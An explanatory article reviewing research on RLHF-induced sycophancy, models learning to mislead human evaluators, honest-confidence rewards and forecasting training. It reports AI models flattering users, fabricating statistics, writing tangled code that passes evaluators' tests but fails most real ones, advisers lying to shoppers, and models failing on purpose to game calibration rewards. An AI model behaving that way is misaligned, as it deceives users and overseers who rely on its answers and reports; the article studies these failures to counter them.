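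Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that confirms it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and don't test it. Whatever its source, the bias favours the view the user expresses, so collecting prompts from both sides of a debate won't remove it.

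Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example, the penalty equals 0.5, which cancels the half-point advantage and leaves agreement at 30%. The paper proves that, of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, the penalized model stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty doesn't improve on the base model. The paper doesn't train a model with it, but cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

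The harder problem is that developers must know which beliefs are false, and if they know that, they could reward correct answers directly. Nobody knows yet whether a user is wrong about next year's inflation, so developers have nothing to penalise.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To test whether real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added hints that the user held a false belief. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that he thinks it can but isn't sure. In other prompts, the model has already answered and the user objects. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to agree with the user in 64 and to correct him in the other 64. They scored the answers with public reward models.

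Three reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, each gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On most prompts, corrective answers scored higher, so training on these scores should make a model less sycophantic there.

They tested that prediction with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. This selects for high reward without any training. If every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one, a model that agreed 30% of the time would agree 76% of the time under best-of-4, because the program would keep a correction only if all four answers were corrections. In the experiment, agreement rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreeing and fell on the others. The researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different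 model, so the pattern depends on the reward model and the prompt rather than on one model's way of writing. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style, because the instructions to agree and to correct probably produced different tones as well as different content, and the experiment didn't control for length or sentiment. The experiment also used small public reward models, whereas companies often use larger private ones.

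### When the rater cannot check the answer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people and reward models both sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. When the researchers used the reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant, to pick the best of N sampled answers, some forms of sycophancy increased as N grew. For the tests on people, however, they instructed a model to write deceptive answers, so the study leaves open whether ordinary training would produce answers that fool people.

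Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks that have known answers. The first task used QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which was right. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and they earned more for correct decisions.

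The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. One was based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and the other on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question. For programming they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, much as their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

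| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. After the model was trained on task-specific judgments, evaluators got 58.5% of their decisions wrong, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

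The evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. Both reading models made up evidence, but some of the untrained model's evidence was nonsense, and its arguments sometimes switched sides halfway through. The trained model made up statistics that sounded authoritative and argued consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

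As a control, Wen and colleagues used the same method to train models on true correctness. Correctness improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often. The failure therefore came from what the raters could see rather than from the learning algorithm. The models had about seven billion parameters and the raters worked under tight time limits, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models or raters with more time.

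The same mechanism could damage calibration by rewarding confident wording. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, and after RLHF their own evaluators more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer to a reading question. Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models give higher scores to assertive answers with little hedging, whether or not they are correct. This evidence is indirect. Under the covariance theorem, if raters choose the more assertive of two equally accurate answers 62% of the time, training with $\beta = 2$ would raise the share of assertive answers from 30% to 54% without making any of them more accurate. Users who took the wording as a sign of the model's confidence would trust the answers too much.

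In a similar failure, GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, became too sycophantic after an update, which OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI said that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. That fits their theory, but a company's explanation of a single incident can't separate the effect of those signals from the effects of other changes in the update.

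### What a stated preference records

RLHF also assumes that a rater's choice reflects a reasonably stable opinion of the two answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption with a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. They noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many explained why they liked a face they had turned down.

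Wu asked 50 online workers to compare pairs of AI answers, 20 pairs each. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu then showed workers the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked for their reasons. Workers noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One worker had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

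Wu concludes that the way researchers ask for preferences helps create them. The results more firmly support a narrower claim, that a rater's explanation is weak evidence of why he chose as he did, which matters for developers who collect explanations to check quality. The broader claim is less secure because the swap came after the worker had chosen, and ordinary data collection would already have recorded the original choice. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the reasons matched the answer the worker had really picked, which suggests that many people remembered something of their choice without noticing the switch. Only 21% of the reasons clearly described the substituted answer, and most of the rest were too vague to match to either.

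Wu's pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and the workers agreed with its existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Averaging over enough comparisons removes random disagreement of this kind, but not a shared preference for agreeable or confident answers.

Developers may also fail to notice when their labels are bad. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels swapped, the reward model had nothing to learn from, and picking the answer it scored highest out of N (best-of-N sampling) did no better than picking at random. But the scores of the selected answers still rose as N grew, as they would with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of four. A rising reward during training is therefore no evidence that the answers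 are getting better.

Replacing the human raters with language models doesn't obviously help. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between answers, then suggested that the answer they hadn't chosen was much better. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median switched 91% of the time. Many of these pairs have no clearly correct choice, so switching isn't always a mistake, but a judge whose choices change so easily adds little information.

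### Sycophancy in the data and models of 2026

If human ratings cause sycophancy, they should favour sycophantic answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons and found a weaker preference for sycophancy than is usually assumed. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. On a test set, its grades matched human grades about 92% of the time.

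In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest. That gap of 10.6 percentage points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, because Chatbot Arena's users pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values.

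These results weaken the claim that people generally want flattery, but a weak preference may still be harmful. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time when ties were excluded. If raters had the same preference when users were wrong, training with $\beta = 2$ would raise agreement from 30% to about 47%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of correct claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

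The researchers also found other causes of sycophancy. A small model trained with an automated judge that valued qualities such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with a judge that played those qualities down. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points without any further training.

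Recent models do well on the simplest sycophancy tests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a group of models including GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sycophancy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. The paper takes this as a sign that the tests have become too easy. On a harder test, with only ten prompts asking for personal advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 with ordinary step-by-step prompting validated the user in 80% of cases, compared with 30% for people.

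Newer models aren't steadily becoming less sycophantic, either. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which was not significantly different from the Gemini 2.0 score.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied how sycophantic advice affects people who receive it. They gave 1,500 participants a choice of economic problems, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot made 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were similarly sycophantic, with no upward trend over time.

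The chatbot's advice brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to drive them further apart. It also made answers to problems with a correct solution somewhat more accurate. A chatbot that leans towards the user can still mention facts the user hadn't considered, and people who know it leans that way can allow for it. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't push them apart.

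Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that the market won't push companies towards ever more flattery, and suggest that current models may already provide about as much validation as people like. That is reassuring, but it is also roughly what one would expect from training on approval, which should settle at the amount of agreement users enjoy, even if a different amount would be more accurate.

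### Rating the advice after its consequences

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the person knows how the advice worked out. But waiting is slow, and exposing people to bad advice in order to train a model would be unethical in many settings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the consequences instead. In this method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next, and the evaluator sees the result before giving a rating.

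They contrast two quantities. Let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit a user can expect when the world is in state $s$ and the conversation has left her in state of mind $z$, which determines what she does next. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s,z)].$$

The foresight value uses the user's own beliefs, $b(z)$, which the adviser's words can change. As long as the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, the adviser can't change the simulator's beliefs, $P_W$, which the hindsight value uses.

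Suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. An adviser who convinces her that it is 95% likely to have 8K raises the foresight value of buying it to 0.9. If the television lacks 8K and the simulator has that information, the hindsight value is −1 whatever the adviser said. Training on hindsight value therefore penalizes a lie that training on foresight value would reward.

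Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the adviser sees a table of three options' features, with some missing, and the user must ask about their one requirement. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable option scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,807 for a television when a suitable one costs $1,475 scores 0.82. A larger language model played both the user and the evaluator.

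With ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell. In the shopping task, one adviser reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true benefit was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the true benefit was +0.18. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. In one conversation, the table didn't show whether the cheapest television could play 3D films. The adviser trained on immediate ratings told the customer that it could, and he bought it. The adviser trained on hindsight ratings told him that the information was missing and recommended the cheaper of the two sets that could definitely play 3D films.

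Two hundred people then tried the two shopping advisers. Each person rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return what they had bought, and the regret rate in the table comes from those decisions.

| Adviser's training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | True benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
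| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two advisers received almost identical immediate ratings, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Satisfaction correlated significantly with true benefit among people who used the honest adviser, but not among those who used the adviser trained on immediate ratings, presumably because people who hear the truth can better judge whether they are getting what they need.

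Hindsight training also helped slightly outside shopping. One test measured how much a model's answers shift when the user's preferences change, with lower scores being better. The original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, while hindsight training lowered it to 0.667.

### Where simulated hindsight falls short

The shopping task is an easy case for a simulator because the table already lists whether a television has 8K resolution, and the simulator only has to reveal it. Most advice worth asking for depends on things nobody has written down yet, which the simulator has to forecast.

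Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator do limited harm, because the adviser can't influence them and so has no incentive to distort them. When they replaced the large simulator with the adviser's own, smaller model, the true benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than with immediate ratings. This is good evidence that a mediocre simulator can discourage lying in this kind of task.

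Such a simulator can't necessarily teach an adviser something that neither model has already learned. Suppose a business plan has a 40% chance of success, but both models learned from the same optimistic articles and estimate 70%. The simulator will show the plan succeeding in about 70% of its runs, so evaluators will reward the adviser for recommending it, and the feedback will not correct the adviser's estimate. Running more simulations would only bring the observed success rate closer to 70%. The adviser would be reporting its actual estimate but would still be badly calibrated, and testing it against the simulator would never reveal the mistake.

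The user's limited view of the outcome causes a different problem, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the adviser trained on hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement. In the main version of the method, evaluators learn only about the chosen item, so nothing in the feedback would show that the customer had overpaid. The personnel manager had the same problem. Showing evaluators the whole table of products would solve it in a shop, but in real life there is often no such table.

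Slow consequences are another difficulty. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings approach the ideal as the simulation runs further into the future, but how far it must run depends on how soon the effects arrive. If a benefit loses 1% of its value with each month of delay, a one-year simulation can miss almost 90% of the total possible value of a lasting decision. A few days of simulation are enough to judge a television, but a career change would require predicting many years, and the simulator's errors would grow over that time.

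The evidence from people is also narrow. The 200 participants saw ten shopping scenarios with answers prepared in advance, and no human study covered the restaurant or course tasks. The researchers checked the simulated evaluator against people's majority choices in another ten scenarios, and it matched all ten. People may be harder to imitate when an outcome takes years or when they disagree about what a good outcome is.

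Good advice can also turn out badly by chance, and a disappointed user may then give it a low rating. A simulator can reduce this problem by running the same decision many times and averaging the results. But the average is only as accurate as the simulator's probabilities, and checking those requires cases where the real outcome is known.

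## Does rewarding correct answers produce honest confidence?

Outcome-based training (RLVR) on mathematics problems and factual quizzes leads language models to get more answers right, but their stated confidence is almost always near 100%. Feedback on these questions is prompt, plentiful and accurate, so good feedback alone is not enough to make a model's confidence match its accuracy.

### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

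Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, that answer earns 0.6 on average, whatever confidence the model states. Answering "I don't know" earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, which is more than the model would get by abstaining.

Rewarding correct answers pushes a model toward certainty even when the reward ignores confidence, because the model earns the full reward on a training question only by putting all of its probability on correct answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems with the GRPO algorithm. On a test of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, although it solved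 only about 40% of them. Certainty is reasonable on training questions that the model has mastered, but it carries over to new questions that the model often gets wrong.

### Adding a score for confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a different reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

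$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The part subtracted is the Brier score for a single answer. At 60% confidence, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36. At 100% confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For the answer with a 60% chance, claiming 100% confidence now earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.36.

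The theorem in the paper has two parts. First, whatever answer the model gives, it earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability, $p$, that the answer is right. Second, a model that does this earns an average reward of $p^2$, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Developers don't need to know $p$ to assign these rewards, only whether each answer was right.

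The second part matters because a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for its Brier score alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but adding it to a reward for correctness can make a model do better by failing on purpose. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and the model also receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, reported with zero confidence, earns 0. If the reward uses the Brier score instead, the 50% answer earns 0.25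 on average, so it is worth attempting.

Damani and colleagues give the general condition. Let $S(p,1)$ be the penalty for a right answer stated with confidence $p$, and $S(p,0)$ the penalty for a wrong one. The bonus for being right, $\lambda$, has to satisfy

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

For the Brier score, the difference is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough.

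One test of this used an artificial task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to either predict the next draw or output −1 with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it almost always output −1 and got nothing right. When trained with the Brier score, it got 34.4% right, with a calibration error of only 0.02. But on a real question-answering dataset, the model trained with the logarithmic score kept answering, and was only slightly less accurate than the one trained with the Brier score.

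Deliberate failure does occur on real data in other experiments. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on questions about short texts, some of which were missing relevant passages. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
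|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier term, doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Failing on purpose gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below about 65% with the logarithmic term, or 50% with the doubled Brier term. As expected, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, and both rewards reduced it to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A logarithmic term with about a fifth of the weight did not cause this loss, so the balance between the two parts of the reward matters as well as the choice of score.

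Satisfying the theory doesn't guarantee good training, either. Tan and colleagues prove that a model can't maximize another reward by failing deliberately, but training with that reward still reduced accuracy on the easier mathematics problems from 53% to 33%. The proof concerns the highest possible reward and doesn't show that a training algorithm will reach it.

### What the trained models learned

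For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They built 20,000 training examples with eight paragraphs each. A third of the examples contained both needed paragraphs, a third contained one, and a third contained neither, so the model had to learn when it lacked evidence. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence.

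They tested the trained models on ordinary HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The table shows discrimination as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

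| Test | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six others | None beyond pretraining | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Six others | Right or wrong only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
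| Six others | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The figures for right-or-wrong training match those of a model that claims 100% confidence in every answer. For such a model, calibration error and Brier score both equal the error rate, and the trained model's error rate was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 during this training, but only because accuracy rose toward confidence that was already too high. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

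RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy, but its confidence scores only modestly separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Assigning every answer 62% confidence, which was the model's overall accuracy, would have given a Brier score of about 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21.

One test question was who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. The model rewarded only for correct answers named the wrong scientist with 100% confidence. The model trained with RLCR also gave a wrong name, but it wrote in its analysis that the name was not well known in the field and gave a confidence of 25%.

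The remaining calibration error of 0.21 outside the training data is large. On obscure factual questions, the RLCR model got 12% right with a calibration error of 0.34, so it was far too confident. On common-sense questions, it got 91% right with an error of 0.30, so it must have been far too cautious. Its confidence differed too little between hard and easy datasets. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, the calibration people learned on one task likewise carried over only partly to others. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

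Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the instruction to think about uncertainty. Asking the model trained only on whether its answers were right to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. *RL-ARC*, a method from 2026, keeps RLCR's reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

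Models seem to retain some information about their likely mistakes even when their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a forecasting model's internal activations to estimate whether the model's answers were right. These estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

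Both rewards in Damani and colleagues' comparison used the same answer key, so feedback quality can't explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.03. A model learns calibration from perfect feedback only if its reward depends on the confidence it states. Learning outcomes sooner might not have made the physicians in the pneumonia study as well calibrated as weather forecasters if nobody graded their probabilities. In wicked settings, then, developers have to fix the reward as well as the feedback.

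### Training reasoning and confidence separately

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so badly judged confidence also lowers the reward for the reasoning that led to a right answer. Ma and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They prove that if a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses tend to be the correct ones, a small training step that improves calibration will lower accuracy. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem that the best possible model is both accurate and calibrated, because the conflict concerns the training steps toward that model.

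Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the two parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence that follows for being close to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. That share indicates the question's difficulty less noisily than a single result does.

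Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B got 60.8% of answers right after DCPO and 56.5% after RLCR. Calibration error was similar for the two methods, at 0.128 and 0.139 respectively, so DCPO's main advantage was in accuracy. On a programming test, the model reached 32.0% accuracy after ordinary training, with a calibration error of 0.393. RLCR reduced the error to 0.231 but lowered accuracy to 26.7%, while DCPO reduced the error to 0.223 with 31.4% accuracy.

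RLCR's losses in mathematics were mostly on the hardest tests. Compared with an ordinarily trained model that also had to state its confidence, it did slightly better on the three tests where both models solved more than half the problems, but worse on two AIME competitions, where both solved fewer than half. RLCR's reward may explain this. A right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one stated with the same confidence $q$, so at 10% confidence being right adds only 0.2 to the reward, compared with 1 in ordinary training. Training with RLCR may therefore do less to improve answers to hard questions. But each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so chance may also have contributed.

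DCPO's own weakness is that it penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, not the squared difference. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper score. Suppose six in ten attempts at a question are right, the model can't tell which, and the target gives equal weight to the attempt's own result and the group's share. The target is then 0.8 for right attempts and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 80% gives an average penalty of 0.20, while the honest 60% gives 0.24. The reward therefore encourages some exaggeration, though DCPO's good results show that this needn't ruin calibration in practice.

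The evidence on whether separation itself helps is mixed. When Ma and colleagues removed it from DCPO, calibration error doubled to 0.258. Damani and colleagues separated the training differently, first training a model on whether its answers were right and then training only its analysis and confidence. This version had a calibration error of 0.08, against 0.03 for RLCR, and an AUROC of only 0.53. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained to be certain may be a poor starting point. DCPO may avoid this problem because it trains both parts at the same time.

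*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that RLCR, DCPO and a third method all improved calibration during training but made discrimination worse. The models stated few different confidence levels for any one question. If a model states 95% in all eight attempts, the algorithm has no more cautious statement to reward. Fine-tuning the models beforehand doubled the number of different confidence levels they tried and improved both calibration and discrimination.

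The basic result holds for several small models. When Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment with OLMo-2-7B, calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.38 after ordinary training and 0.09 after RLCR. The improvement was smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, from 0.36 to 0.23. None of the models these three groups tested had more than about eight billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method works on the much larger models most people use.

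### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also use test scores to choose between models and training methods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests help sustain false confidence. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. When they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

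Part of the problem starts in pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers simply as right or wrong.

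OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the same research, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model ahead, though it made almost three times as many errors.

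Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model with each question to answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 3 for a target of 75%. With a penalty of 1, the older OpenAI model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. That comparison is a little unfair, since neither model was told about a penalty and either might have abstained more often if it had been.

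Tan and colleagues prove that averaging this proposal's tests over many targets gives a reward for honest confidence. RLCR's reward is the special case in which a target $t$ has density $2(1-t)$, so low targets come up more often than high ones. Stating 60% confidence then gives the same average reward as answering when the target is below 60% and abstaining otherwise.

Using many targets matters. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a single fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which taught it whether to attempt a question but little about how sure to be. When they later told it not to abstain, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training.

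Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on right-or-wrong tests, but they don't measure how much such tests influence developers. The newer OpenAI model is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in return for fewer errors. Still, false confidence remains common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study from November, found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedging was somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But when models answered questions that lacked necessary information, they stated an assumption or mentioned the gap in only 5.7% of cases.

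Anyone with an answer key can quickly find this sort of overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with its results. A user who asks about the effects of a pension reform over 30 years has no answer key, and a model trained only on whether its answers are right or wrong may sound as certain about the reform as it does about arithmetic.

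## Can a model learn from events that happen once and resolve late?

Someone who forecasts national elections may see a dozen in a career, years apart. Developers of language models avoid the wait by training on past events, showing a model only news from before each event and rewarding its forecast according to the outcome. This is useful only if the outcome isn't already in the model's training text, so developers look for events that happened after that text ends.

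### How old news becomes training data

One source of questions is prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, one of the largest such markets. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and retrieved headlines from before that date. A 14-billion-parameter model read the headlines, reasoned about them and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score.

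Markets are limited to the questions their users think of, so other developers create questions from news articles. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started with about 248,000 articles from outlets such as CNN and the Irish Times. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, each with a short answer taken from the text. Another checked that the article settled the answer and removed hints about it from the question. Of about 745,000 questions, 52,183 remained. A typical question asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, so the forecasting model has to give a name as well as its confidence.

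In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) wrote questions using only news from before the cutoff. A second language model with access to later news then determined what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. The model in training never saw the later news. This process produced 5,120 training examples.

Developers can also train models on events that haven't resolved yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a live training environment with rewards based on real-world outcomes. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, but the model gets no reward until the event resolves.

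### What replaying the past can and can't fix

Replay removes the delay, and it also removes two problems that the personnel manager and the waiter had but weather forecasters don't. The developer learns the outcome whatever the model predicted, and the prediction can't change an event that is already over.

Sparsity is harder to remove. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that US presidential elections happen once every four years, each in different circumstances. Few questions in a set of 50,000 closely resemble any one election, so the model has to learn from questions that are less similar.

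In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) create several forecasting tasks from each event by asking about it on different dates as evidence builds up. They turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks and scored each forecast against the final outcome. But there were still only 1,028 outcomes to learn from, so if an outsider wins an election, a model learns from the same surprising result in every forecast about it.

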